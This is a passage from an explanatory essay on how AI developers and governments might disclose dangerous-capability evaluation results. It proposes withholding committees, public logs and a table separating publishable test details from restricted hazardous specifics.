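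Governments' role in this is less visible. Some developers already give national AI safety institutes details of their tests. In May 2026, however, the Forum was still exploring how its members' arrangement could include governments, and US officials have since refused to disclose how the federal testing framework works. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted general findings published for democratic accountability and sensitive details shared through protected channels, but these channels are developing faster than the public's ability to check them.

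A company that decides alone what to withhold can use security as an excuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside specialist. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how serious the harm might be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. A public log would list the categories of withheld material, who signed the decision and when the committee would reconsider it. Setting that date gives withholding some of the value that waiting had in the earlier example, provided that someone investigates before then.

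### What can be public without naming an agent or method?

The Forum's tiers and the STREAM criteria suggest a practical standard.

| Item | Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Its type and scale, such as an outbreak that kills more than 100,000 people | The agent that might cause it |
| Actor | Training, resources and size of team | Intelligence about particular people or groups |
| Capability | The general skill, and whether it helps with planning or physical work | The detailed sequence of steps and the points where help would matter most |
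| Test design | The number and format of questions, the human comparison group, whether safeguards were on, and one redacted example | Hazardous questions and answers, and methods of drawing them out |
| Uncertainty | Sample sizes, margins of error, and how far experts disagreed | Technical details in the experts' comments |
| Decision rule | The results that would lead to stronger safeguards, fixed before testing | Normally nothing |

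The decision rule is usually the safest of these to publish, because it can describe what the company will do without describing how an attack works. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company states in advance that a score below 60% on an easy test would be strong evidence that the model lacks a certain ability, while a higher score would lead to more testing. Many companies are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks, gave them a median score of 18%, and found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

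With these six items, outsiders could notice a missing comparison group, calculate a margin of error and check whether a company followed its own rule. They couldn't repeat a private test, judge how closely a harmless task resembles the dangerous one, or tell whether the company identified the right stages. Reviewers with full access could examine all of these, but they would also need to look for routes the company never considered, which even the unredacted version would omit.
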